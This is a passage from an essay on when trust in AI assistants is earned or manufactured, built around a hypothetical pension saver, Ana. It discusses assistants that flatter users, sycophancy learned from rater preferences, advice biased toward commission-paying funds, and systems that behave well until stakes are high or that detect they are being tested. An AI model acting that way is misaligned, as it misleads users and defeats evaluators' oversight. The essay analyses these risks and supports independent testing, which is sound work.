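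Stone and Mittelstadt answer three objections to this approach. The first is that millions of people can't vote on the design of every system, and if representatives vote for them, those representatives have more influence than they do. Drawing on Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt reply that institutions can reduce this inequality if voters choose between policies as well as candidates, and can contest decisions and remove those who made them.

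Critics also object that voters and politicians lack technical knowledge. Stone and Mittelstadt compare AI companies with insurers. Parliament decides who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers must hold and what kinds of discrimination they must avoid, but leaves them to calculate each customer's premium. It could similarly decide whether an AI pension assistant may accept commissions, and whether savers must have another way to reach their money, without voting on how to train the model.

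The remaining objection is that real democracies are unequal. Wealthy people and companies have more influence on legislation than Ana does, and AI companies are among the wealthiest. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that legitimacy comes in degrees. A flawed but reasonably equal process confers some legitimacy, while one that falls too far short of equal influence confers none. That seems right, but it means a company can't prove its legitimacy just by citing a law, because how the law was made also matters. A company gains little legitimacy from a clause that its own lobbyists wrote.

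Legitimacy also depends heavily on what a legislature has authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a British trial of a chatbot, powered by ChatGPT, that answered questions about government services. The government had democratic authority to run those services, but Stone and Mittelstadt worry that the arrangement also gave OpenAI some control over the public's dealings with the state, which may be illegitimate. A law that simply permitted "AI assistance" would be too broad to remove this worry, just as broad terms of service don't tell Ana what she is agreeing to. Lazar holds that authority must come from the community subject to the power, but assistants cross borders. When a company replaces its model, it changes the advice people receive in dozens of countries at once, and no parliament represents all of them. Each country can set conditions for its own market, though a small one may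 have to take the product as it is or do without.

Democratic authorisation faces another difficulty if people come to trust AI assistants about politics. Suppose a third of voters ask the same assistant to explain a bill that would restrict the company that makes it. A slight bias in the assistant's answers might decide the vote, and the company would then have helped produce the authorisation its power rests on. Newspapers also report on laws that affect their owners, and democracies have survived this partly because readers could compare papers and see what each had told the public. An assistant answers each voter privately and perhaps differently, so outsiders would have to test it systematically to discover a bias. Unless testers independent of the company can do this, a vote in the company's favour would be weaker evidence that the public had authorised its power.

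## When trust is earned: trust caused by trustworthiness

Ana also needs her trust in the company's assistant to be well founded, whatever gives the company a right to its power. Researchers first studied this problem in industry. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the early 1980s, when computers began to advise people at work. Users often followed the advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. In other cases, operators paid too little attention to information from control systems, which contributed to accidents. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines changes, to help users of decision aids match their trust to what the aids could do.

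### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two kinds of failure their usual names. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

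Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two can diverge, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or be so confident in her own skill that she does the job herself. But people tend to rely on automation they trust, so misuse and disuse depend partly on how well their trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

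Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be far off in particular cases. Suppose Ana's assistant is right 90 per cent of the time about funds and 60 per cent of the time about tax, and she expects it to be right 75 per cent of the time about both. Her estimate matches the average, but she trusts the assistant too little about funds and too much about tax. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity. It would also lack temporal specificity if it stayed the same after an update made the assistant worse. It would have poor resolution if large differences in capability changed it only slightly, for instance if she trusted an excellent assistant barely more than a mediocre one.

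Users' trust depends to some extent on the task. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 people, participants trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references. The survey didn't measure ChatGPT's performance, so it can't show whether their trust matched how well ChatGPT does each task.

Calibrating trust well doesn't require suspicion. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, though this needs more research.

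Being trustworthy also requires more than skill. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people base their trust on three qualities: ability, integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts) and benevolence (having intentions that match the truster's interests). An earlier study by Lee and Neville Moray had drawn similar distinctions for machines, and Lee and See adopt them. Users can look at a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Purpose takes the place of benevolence, so a user can ask whose interests a pension assistant serves without assuming that it has feelings.

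Lee and See note that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. Stable trust helps whoever wants to be trusted, but not always the user. If Ana's assistant gets worse, she is better off if her trust in it is volatile enough to fall.

We can't infer from calibration alone whether it would fall, because the flattered Ana of version B might be perfectly calibrated by luck. We need to know what causes her trust.

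### Jacovi's definition of warranted trust

The most exact account of this causal idea comes from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and his co-authors. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that people always trust an AI system to keep some contract, which may be explicit or merely understood. They take the idea from Hawley's and Tallant's work on trust and commitment. A contract could be that the system will give correct answers, keep data private or treat applicants of different races equally. Their definitions run as follows:

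- A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she sees no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This is the case if someone could, at least in theory, change the system's capacity to keep the contract and thereby change her trust. Otherwise her trust is unwarranted.

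Warranted trust is what we have been calling earned trust. Jacovi and his colleagues likewise call distrust warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. They consider warranted distrust useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for the things it does well.

Stating the contract can change whether we judge a system trustworthy. Jacovi and his colleagues imagine a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and is right only half the time. Suppose it assesses loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and a loan officer learns that it is right about 80 per cent of the salaried applicants and 20 per cent of the self-employed. If she follows it for the salaried and does the opposite for the self-employed, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. The model's overall accuracy is still 50 per cent, but she can anticipate when it will be right, which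 Jacovi and his colleagues consider the purpose of trusting it.

Their example of unwarranted trust is a system with a polished interface. Well-funded developers can afford both good design and a good model, so the two often go together, and a user who prefers the better-looking product may do well. But the design doesn't make the predictions accurate. If the interface causes her trust, someone could ruin the predictions without affecting that trust, so it is unwarranted. If the accuracy causes it, her trust would fall when the accuracy did.

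Jacovi and his colleagues describe two ways trust can become warranted. A user has *intrinsic* trust when she understands how the system reaches its decisions and finds that it reasons as she thinks it should. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims. A plausible explanation isn't enough if it doesn't reflect how the system actually reached its answer. The user also needs some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a few simple questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know which questions a doctor ought to ask can't have intrinsic trust in its diagnosis.

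*Extrinsic* trust rests on the system's observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The user may learn of this behaviour from an expert, ordinary use or a test set (a collection of cases with known answers). Whatever the source, she is trusting the method of evaluation. That method is reliable only if the cases resemble those she will bring to the system, conditions don't change much afterwards, and the score measures whether the system keeps the contract she cares about.

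In version A, Ana relies on published test results, so her trust is extrinsic. If the testers asked only about savers in their thirties, the results may be a poor measure of how well the assistant advises someone in her fifties who has no time to recover from a loss. Her trust would still fall if the assistant did badly in the tests, but the assistant could become worse at advising people her age without her finding out.

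### Measuring how much trust is earned

Because the definition is causal, an experiment could show whether trust meets it. Jacovi and his colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a system, changing how trustworthy the system is, and measuring their trust again. Researchers could make the system worse, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

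Suppose researchers recruit two groups of savers to manage imaginary pensions with an assistant's help. Each participant receives a bonus that depends on how her pension does, because Jacovi and his colleagues argue that merely asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. At first the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and both groups rate their trust in it at 80 out of 100. The researchers then secretly reduce its accuracy to 60 per cent without changing its interface or tone. After another round of advice, trust has fallen to 50 in the first group but only to 78 in the second.

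The first group's trust fell when the assistant's accuracy fell, so at least 30 points of it were earned. The remaining 50 points may reflect the assistant still being right more often than not, or they may come from the interface. The researchers could find out more by reducing the accuracy again. Trust and accuracy both fell by 30 points, but this does not prove that the group was well calibrated, since a point on a questionnaire is not equivalent to a percentage point of accuracy.

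In the second group, the number of correct recommendations fell by a third, but trust hardly changed. Participants may have seen the mistakes and ignored them, in which case something other than accuracy sustained nearly all their trust. Or they may have had no chance to see the mistakes. If each participant received ten recommendations and checked one, her chance of catching an error would have risen from 10 to 40 per cent, and most participants would still have noticed nothing. The researchers could test these explanations by showing the second group which recommendations were wrong. If trust then fell to 50, the participants had been willing to adjust their trust but had lacked the information. If it stayed near 78, their trust was largely unearned. In either case, a company outside the laboratory that let its assistant get worse would keep nearly all the discretion such users had given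 it.

The experiment would also need a control group in which the assistant's accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, because people may lose some enthusiasm for any assistant over an afternoon. If trust in the control group fell by 5 points, the researchers could attribute only 25 points of the first group's 30-point drop to the lower accuracy.

### A trustworthy system trusted for the wrong reason

Some trust is unwarranted under this definition even though it will never lead to disappointment. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient who takes an excellent physician's advice merely because the physician is a distant friend of her sister-in-law. Another patient trusts an equally good AI system because it is convenient to use. Both get the right drug, so criticising them may seem pedantic.

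According to the article, someone who trusts in this way will probably also trust a physician or system that doesn't deserve it. AI systems make the problem more pressing because a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. A patient who trusted the old system only because it was convenient will find the new one just as convenient, and she has no other reason for her trust that would lead her to notice the change.

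But the reason for trust can be indirect. Suppose Ana chose her assistant because a friend who works in finance recommended it. If the friend follows the test results and would warn Ana if the assistant got worse, Ana's trust is earned, because it depends on the assistant's quality through her friend. Her trust isn't earned if the friend recommended the assistant because she likes its voice. Most people have to trust experts and institutions this way, and it would be absurd to require everyone to run the tests themselves.

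Jacovi's definition needs two amendments. Taken literally, it makes almost all trust warranted, because a system could theoretically become so bad that anyone would lose faith in it. Even the flattered Ana of version B would probably stop trusting an assistant that told her to spend her pension on lottery tickets. It is more useful to measure how much trust would change after a moderate decline in trustworthiness, as the proposed experiment does. The second amendment is that trust must change in the same direction as trustworthiness. If developers improved an assistant by making it admit when it was unsure, some users might trust it less. We would not call their trust earned just because it responded to the assistant's trustworthiness.

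### A deceiver with a good record

A swindler borrows 100 euros from a neighbour and repays it on time. He does the same with 500 and then 1,000 euros, then borrows 20,000 and disappears. The neighbour trusted him because of his real record of repayment. If he had been unable to repay the small loans, she wouldn't have trusted him with the large one. So her trust seems to fit the definition of earned trust, although he intended to betray her from the start.

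Whether her trust was warranted depends on the contract, meaning what she trusted him to do. The swindler was trustworthy about repaying small loans, and her trust in him to do that was warranted. But she also trusted him to repay a large one, and his record would have looked the same whether or not he meant to, so her trust didn't depend on his intention to repay. Trustworthiness also has to include more than capability, since he may have been capable of repaying the 20,000 euros but lacked the disposition to do it.

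Jacovi and his colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that an AI system has no real intent and that its capabilities are well defined. But training can produce a system that behaves well in ordinary cases and badly in rare, important ones, even if the system has no intentions in any deep sense. The company behind the system can have intentions, too. It could have the system give impartial advice for three years to build a loyal following, then start selling recommendations.

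Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, use a simple game to explain when such a betrayal pays. A trusted party who honours trust receives a payoff *R* and may get to play again. If he abuses it, he receives a larger payoff *T*, but the relationship ends. If *δ* is the probability of another round, honouring trust for as long as the relationship lasts is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) on average. A purely self-interested party will therefore honour trust only if

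*R*/(1 − *δ*) > *T*

Let *R* be 10 and *T* be 40. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, honesty is worth 100, which is more than *T*, so he behaves well. With a 50 per cent chance, it is worth only 20, so he betrays.

In these terms, a company with a long record of good conduct might betray its users if it came to expect a shorter future, perhaps because it was close to bankruptcy. It might also do so if betrayal became more profitable. The game keeps *T* fixed, but in practice trust tends to raise it, because users who trust an assistant give it more access and more to decide. If the company's good record led users to hand over entire pensions, and *T* grew from 40 to 200, betrayal would be more profitable than good conduct even with a 90 per cent chance of another round.

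Many people and firms are honest even when it costs them money, so the game doesn't predict that every company will do this. But it explains why a record is weak evidence about situations with much higher stakes.

### Competence and alignment

A system can also be very good at its task, and never change, while serving someone other than its user. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant much like Schneier's hotel-recommending chatbot. It books a user's holidays but is designed to favour companies that have paid for access to her. The bookings may still go smoothly, and she may enjoy every trip.

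Manzini and her colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, distinguish competence from alignment. A competent assistant has the skills to do its job, and an aligned one acts in line with the user's values and interests. They apply the same distinction to developers, who need the competence to build a good assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that serves its users. Developers often want to please users because this sells the product, but they also want to make money in ways that may conflict with users' interests. Users find it hard to judge how a developer has settled such conflicts, because the developer knows far more about what the system optimises for.

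Suppose the tests in Ana's case count a recommendation as correct if the fund suits someone of her age and means. Twenty funds meet this standard, and her assistant always picks the one that pays its company a commission. It gets full marks, although that fund charges savers half a percentage point a year more than the cheapest of the twenty. On savings of 50,000 euros, Ana pays an extra 250 euros a year, and a million savers like her pay an extra 250 million. Her trust that the assistant will find a suitable fund is earned, because she would withdraw it if the test results got worse. She also trusts it to choose the fund in her interest, but that trust is not earned, because the tests would give the same result whether or not it did.

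So trust earned in one respect can support a power that people would reject if they knew how the company used it. The better the assistant is at choosing suitable funds, the less reason Ana has to suspect anything.

Jacovi's account treats confidence in a developer as trust between people. It doesn't define warranted trust, in its causal sense, for that kind of trust, and leaves the subject to future work. Manzini and her colleagues think users need evidence about the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and the outside rules and bodies that oversee both. Even if a company tested its model very thoroughly and published every result, Ana would still want to know whether its sales department can change the recommendations.

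### Signs that are hard to fake

People usually can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they look for signs of it, such as a good reputation or a shared home town. But anyone who wants to exploit them has a reason to display the same signs. So before deciding whether to trust a person, people have to decide whether to trust the signs. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta call this the secondary problem of trust, as Cook explains in *Trust in Society*. Bacharach and Gambetta use signalling theory, which studies when signs convey reliable information, to work out when imitation will fail.

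A sign is informative if displaying it is worthwhile for a trustworthy party but not for an untrustworthy one. Przepiorka and Diekmann give the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. A dealer who knows his cars will break down would lose too much money on repairs, but the guarantee costs an honest dealer little because few customers will claim on it. A sign can therefore be reliable even if honest people give up little to display it, as long as dishonest people would lose too much by faking it.

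Taxi drivers decide every night which passengers to trust enough to pick up. Farnam Street quotes Gambetta and Heather Hamill's book *Streetwise*, in which experienced drivers stop only at well-lit corners. An honest passenger gives up almost nothing by waiting under a street lamp, but a robber who does the same runs a greater risk that a witness or a camera will see him get in.

Przepiorka and Diekmann's game shows how much a sign of trustworthiness has to cost. Suppose a party can pay for a sign before the other person decides whether to trust him, and that he receives 5 if she doesn't. With the earlier payoffs, a party with a 90 per cent chance of another round gains 95 (100 − 5) from being trusted, while one who plans to betray her gains 35 (40 − 5). Only the first would pay 50 for the sign, but both would pay 20, so a sign at that price wouldn't help her tell them apart.

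This is why a confident tone or a promise to put users first is poor evidence. A language model can produce either one for a bad product almost as easily as for a good one. A promise of compensation is better evidence. Suppose a company earns 30 euros from each recommendation and has to pay 1,000 euros for each bad one. If one recommendation in a hundred is bad, compensation costs the company an average of 10 euros per recommendation, and it still makes a profit. If ten in a hundred are bad, it pays an average of 100 euros and loses 70 euros per recommendation.

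Such signs may fail just when they are most needed. A swindler who stands to gain 200 from being trusted will spend 50 on looking honest. A rich company might pay compensation for a bad assistant for years if it expected to dominate the market afterwards. As trust confers more power, imitating trustworthiness becomes more profitable, so a sign has to cost more to fake before it proves anything.

Signs of trustworthiness can also be unnecessary. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their theory in laboratories in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. They expected people to trust more when the other party could pay for a sign, at least when the chance of meeting a long-term partner was otherwise too low to make trust worthwhile. The opportunity to signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it reduced it. They attribute this to the many participants who honoured trust even though they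 would have earned more by abusing it. These were games for money between strangers, so the results are weak evidence of how users would respond to a company's guarantee. But they suggest that demanding proof of good faith can be counterproductive when most people already act in good faith.

### What independent evaluation adds

A company that tests its own assistant can choose the questions, repeat the test until the result is good and keep quiet about the failures. If an independent body chooses the questions and publishes whatever it finds, a bad assistant can't easily pass, because the easiest way to do well on unfamiliar questions is usually to have the ability they test. An untrustworthy company would therefore find a pass hard to fake.

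Independent evaluators can also investigate what users can't. They could create accounts for a thousand imaginary savers and compare the assistant's recommendations when a fund pays a commission and when it doesn't. This would expose the bias that the earlier tests missed. To look for a deceiver with a good record, they could give some of those savers very large pensions and see whether the assistant treats them differently. That test would be useless if the assistant could tell that the savers were imaginary. The evaluators would have to repeat these tests whenever the developer changed the model. If a year of such work cost 500,000 euros, that would be 50 cents for each of a million users, far less than any of them would spend checking the advice on their own.

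Relying on evaluators creates a second problem, which is whether to trust them. Jacovi and his colleagues point out that an expert who vouches for a system may not be vulnerable to its decisions, and that trusting the expert is a matter of trust between people. An evaluator that depends on the company for fees or access has a reason to be lenient. Ana can't inspect the evaluator's work any more than she can inspect the assistant's, but she can find out who pays the evaluator, whether it has ever failed a product, and whether a second evaluator paid by someone else got the same results.

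## When trust is manufactured: definition and tests

Ana's trust in version B is unearned, because a worthless assistant could give her the same compliments in the same confident tone. But trust can be unearned without being manufactured. If Ana trusted the assistant because it happened to share a name with her favourite aunt, she would trust it for a bad reason, but nobody would have produced that trust.

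### A definition in three steps

A feature of a system's design or presentation manufactures trust if it meets three conditions:

1. It raises people's trust in the system.
2. It would raise their trust at least as much if the system were untrustworthy.
3. It is there because it raises trust or use.

A feature has to work to meet this definition. Compliments that users find cloying do not manufacture trust, whatever the designers hoped.

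An experiment can show whether a feature would work as well for a bad system. Jacovi and his colleagues proposed changing a system's accuracy and measuring how much trust changes with it. Researchers could vary the feature too. Suppose they give savers one of four versions of a pension assistant, make each version right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and get these average trust ratings out of 100:

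| Version of the assistant | Trust when it is right 90 per cent of the time | Trust when it is right 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60 | 30 |
| Plain text with links to sources | 80 | 30 |
| Warm tone | 80 | 50 |
| Compliments | 80 | 75 |

Links, a warm tone and compliments each add 20 points to users' trust in a good assistant. Links add nothing to trust in a poor one, because users who follow them find that the sources don't support its advice. The trust that links produce is therefore earned. A warm tone adds 20 points whether the assistant is good or poor. Those points are unearned, although the rest of users' trust still falls when accuracy does. Compliments add 45 points to trust in the poor assistant, perhaps because people who feel clever stop checking. They do more damage than a warm tone because they add unearned trust and also make users less responsive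 to the assistant's mistakes.

The last condition is that the feature is there because of its effect on trust or use. This rules out accidents such as the aunt's name. It also rules out a readable typeface, which may make a product look more trustworthy but would be there anyway because people have to read the text. The condition includes use because companies seldom measure trust directly. They are more likely to count how often users come back and how many recommendations they follow, and to keep whatever features increase those numbers.

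### Whether anyone has to intend it

Although the word "manufactured" suggests a plan, it has also been used for influence that nobody directs. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, in *Public Opinion* (1922), wrote about the "manufacture of consent", in which leaders and publicists shape what citizens agree to by controlling what they learn about events. He thought this could be useful, since citizens often can't tell where their common interests lie. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky borrowed the phrase for *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), a critique of the American news media. They argued that ownership, advertising and dependence on official sources filter the news without anyone having to direct the result.

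Flattery in AI systems can arise in a similar way. After a language model learns to produce text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. They show raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If raters prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 times out of 100, the model learns to flatter over many thousands of comparisons, even though the raters may not notice their preference and the engineers may dislike flattery. Raters who can't check an answer also have to judge it by how convincing it seems, so training rewards whatever makes answers seem trustworthy.

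This flattery is there because people responded well to it, so it is not an accident, even though nobody planned it. Biologists similarly say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, without meaning that anyone designed them. So a feature can be there because it raises trust, even if nobody intended it to. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly focuses on non-accidental influence, and mentions recommender systems and generative AI.

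Intention still matters for blame. A company that failed to foresee that its system would flatter users has made a mistake. If it then discovers the flattery and keeps it because fewer users come back without it, it has chosen to manufacture trust.

### What counts as manipulation

If the assistant in version B manipulates Ana, her consent to its proposals may be invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most medical ethicists think manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

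On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as many people believe. But this is a very strict test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ways in which a man called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants, such as charming her, making her feel guilty, or making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. We could reasonably call all of these manipulation, yet Tonya can still think about what to do. Ana can too. The compliments persuade her that she is good with money, and she infers that an assistant that agrees with her must be good with money as well. Her inference is poor, but on a strict version of this account nobody has manipulated her, because she is still reasoning.

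Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Ana probably notices the compliments, but she may not know how they affect her or why the assistant gives them. Hardly anyone fully understands what influences them, so the three judge whether an influence is hidden by what people can normally assume. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the officials had acted on bribes from the alcohol industry, the influence would be hidden, even though the picture was in plain view. Most users probably assume that an assistant is friendly because this makes it pleasant to use, so its manner is hardly a hidden influence. But they may also assume that an adviser who praises their decisions thinks the decisions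 are good. If the assistant praises everybody, that assumption is wrong and the praise is a hidden influence.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can see an influence clearly and still be its victims. In one of his examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how advertisers target people. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that anyone who sees an influence can take it into account. On their view, someone who can't resist the influence is being coerced, and someone who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits Zaire well, because nobody is forcing her and she doesn't regard the advertisements as a reason to have a child.

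Klenk has another objection, which matters more for AI companies. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company's conduct stops counting as manipulation once the victim notices it, even if the company changes nothing. Users who could have noticed would then seem partly to blame, and governments might try to educate them when they should be regulating the company. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, but Klenk points out that Susser and co-authors explicitly reject that definition.

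Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without regard to whether it will show her any reasons she has for doing so. She may have good reasons, and he may even care about them, but they don't affect his choice of method. Klenk later called this the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, while many manipulators are clever schemers.

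We can apply this account to a product by asking whether its designers would have chosen a feature even if it had shown users no reasons. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users messages about being mindful. The messages are manipulative if the company would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. The compliments in version B give Ana no reason to think the advice is good. If the company behind version B keeps them because they bring users back, it is manipulating her, whether or not she notices.

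Flattery that nobody planned is harder to classify, because Klenk's definition requires someone with an aim. He suggests that machines may be inherently careless in how they influence people, since most of them can't understand what a reason is. That is less obvious for language models that can discuss reasons at length. It is probably more useful to ask whether training rewarded them for giving good reasons or only for winning approval.

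Klenk's definition is also very broad. Under it, parents who get a small child into her coat by turning it into a game are manipulating her, and so are many sellers. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But then Ana's consent isn't invalid just because the compliments are manipulative in his sense. If it were, many ordinary purchases would be invalid too.

A company isn't entitled to pick the tone that makes users least critical just because every assistant needs some tone and any tone will affect trust. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, have argued on similar grounds that there is no neutral way to present a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but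 this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

### Baier's test, endorsement and the causal test

Baier proposes judging trust by whether it would survive if each person learned what the other was relying on. This test doesn't require a definition of manipulation. Her main example is an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. He may trust her because they want the same things for the children. But he may also count on her fear of losing his financial support, while she may count on his failure to notice that she is raising their daughters to overthrow men like him. If they found this out about each other, she would look for ways to become less vulnerable to him, and he would start paying attention.

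Baier concludes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Fear, ignorance and gullibility usually would weaken, while love, concern for a common good and professional pride usually wouldn't and may even grow stronger. Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, summarises the test as being that a trust relationship is sound if it can survive each party knowing why the other relies on it to continue.

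In version B, the company relies on Ana's weakness for compliments and on her not checking the advice. If it told her so, she would probably become less susceptible and more careful, so the relationship fails the test. In version A, the company relies on her wish for good advice, and it could tell her that without losing anything. Baier's test also covers what Ana relies on, the company's wish to do well in independent tests. A company that knew she relied on this might train its assistant on the test questions and neglect its other advice. So even the relationship in version A passes only if the company can't easily exploit her reasons for trusting it.

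Baier accepts that some trust relationships can involve fear or ignorance. Trust in the police partly depends on fear, and people can trust intelligence officers while knowing that the officers keep secrets from them. She also warns that examining the roots of trust can destroy it even when they are healthy. It may therefore be wise to apply the test only where some distrust already exists, though she calls this a very risky bet on the justice of one's system of trust. There is less reason to avoid examining trust in a company than trust in a spouse, since a company has no feelings to hurt and outsiders can do the examining.

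Another test is whether the user would endorse her trust if she knew how it arose and reflected on it. Philosophers of autonomy have developed similar ideas about desires. Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wants to be free of his craving from one who is content with it, and John Christman added that people should be able to accept how they acquired a desire. In version B, we would tell Ana that the assistant praises everyone and ask whether she still stands by her trust in it. But the assistant may have shaped the standards she uses to answer, which is also a problem for Beetham's standard for power, so she would do better to think about it with someone else.

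A user may learn how her trust in a system was produced and keep trusting the system without endorsing that process. Similarly, a smoker may know all about tobacco marketing, wish it had never worked on him, and still light a cigarette. The causal test for earned trust is whether trust would fall if the system became less trustworthy. This test requires neither the user's knowledge nor her approval, so researchers can apply it without telling her anything.

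### Cases where the tests disagree

A doctor's white coat may make patients trust her more, but the trust it adds doesn't vary with her skill. The coat still passes Baier's test, because patients can know that she wears it partly to inspire confidence and think no worse of her. Most patients would probably endorse their trust too, and with some justification. If a hospital controls who wears its coats, a coat is evidence that the wearer is a qualified doctor, though not that she is a good one. If an AI system appears on screen as a figure in a white coat, and no medical board has licensed it or could strike it off, the coat isn't evidence of qualification or skill.

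Suppose that Ana finds plain answers cold and sets her assistant to a friendly tone. She knows why it is friendly and approves, so her trust seems to pass both Baier's test and the endorsement test. But the tone may still make her more confident in the pension advice, and this extra confidence would remain if the advice got worse. We have to find out whether she endorses the extra trust as well as the tone. She may well not, since she only asked for a pleasant conversation.

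Knowing what a system is doesn't always weaken its influence. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him spend months building ELIZA, a program that played a therapist. She understood that it was just software, but soon after she began typing to it, she wanted him to leave the room. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026) uses the story to argue that teaching people how chatbots work won't protect them, because the problem often lies in what they want rather than what they know.

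A user may know that a company engineered its assistant's warmth to win her trust, and trust the assistant more all the same. Her trust passes Baier's test, because knowing what the company relies on does not weaken it. But if she wishes she were less easily moved, she doesn't endorse her trust. It also fails the causal test, because the warmth would affect her just as much if the assistant were bad. On Klenk's account the company is manipulating her, but it isn't if manipulation has to be hidden. Baier assumes that people normally have enough self-respect to resent exploitation, and she admits that otherwise "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass her test. She therefore presents it as an appropriate test, not the only one.

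Such a user's behavior also matters. If she enjoys the warmth but checks every figure, she has little trust, and the company gains little discretion. The secretary's request for privacy suggests that she took the conversation personally, but it doesn't show that she would have followed ELIZA's advice.

A reliable assistant can also flatter. Suppose that Ana has read the test results, as in version A, and that her assistant also compliments her. Either would be enough to make her trust it. If the company removed the compliments, the results would still convince her. But if the assistant got worse and she learned of it, the compliments might keep her trust just as high. She would probably endorse her trust today by pointing to the results, even though it no longer depends on them. Only a test that changes the assistant's quality would reveal this. The company therefore can't excuse the flattery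 by saying that its assistant is good, because the flattery starts to matter when the assistant gets worse and Ana's trust ought to fall.

Only the causal test belongs in the definition of manufactured trust, because it shows whether a company could let its system deteriorate and still keep its users' trust. The other tests are more useful for judging how the company treats its users. Baier's test identifies tactics that would stop working if the company disclosed them, and the endorsement test helps show whether a user would agree to what the company is doing.

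### Can people consent to manufactured trust?

The difference between earned and manufactured trust is independent of whether people chose to use the system, so there are four combinations:

| | Earned | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen** | Version A: Ana picks an assistant that did well in independent tests. | Version B: Ana picks an assistant herself, and its compliments and confident tone win her trust. |
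| **Imposed** | Version C: Ana's pension provider replaces its staff with an assistant, and the test results convince her that it is good. | The provider replaces its staff with the flattering assistant from version B. |

The table leaves out unearned trust that arises by accident, and it treats trust as wholly earned or wholly manufactured, though most people's trust is probably a mixture. Strictly speaking, a provider can require people to use an assistant but can't make them feel confident in it on command.

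An organisation that imposes a system on people has a reason to manufacture their trust even if they can't leave, because people who trust the system resist it less. Suspicious customers keep copies, question figures and complain to regulators. A benefits office could give its chatbot a human name and a sympathetic manner, and receive fewer appeals without making better decisions.

If manufactured trust were always unchosen, the cell for version B would be empty. Whether Ana really chose in version B depends on when the flattery began. She picked the assistant before it had flattered her, so the flattery can't have affected that decision. It may have affected later ones, such as following the assistant's recommendation or, after a few months, giving it access to her account. The company can't cite her agreement as permission for the flattery if the flattery produced it.

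People can consent to manufactured trust if they do so beforehand and know what they are agreeing to. A nervous passenger might ask a flight attendant to sound reassuring whatever happens. He knows he can't learn anything about the state of the engines from her voice, but he wants to feel confident anyway. Because he has consented, she doesn't wrong him by doing as he asks. His trust is still manufactured, and not well founded, because her voice would calm him just as well on an unsafe plane.

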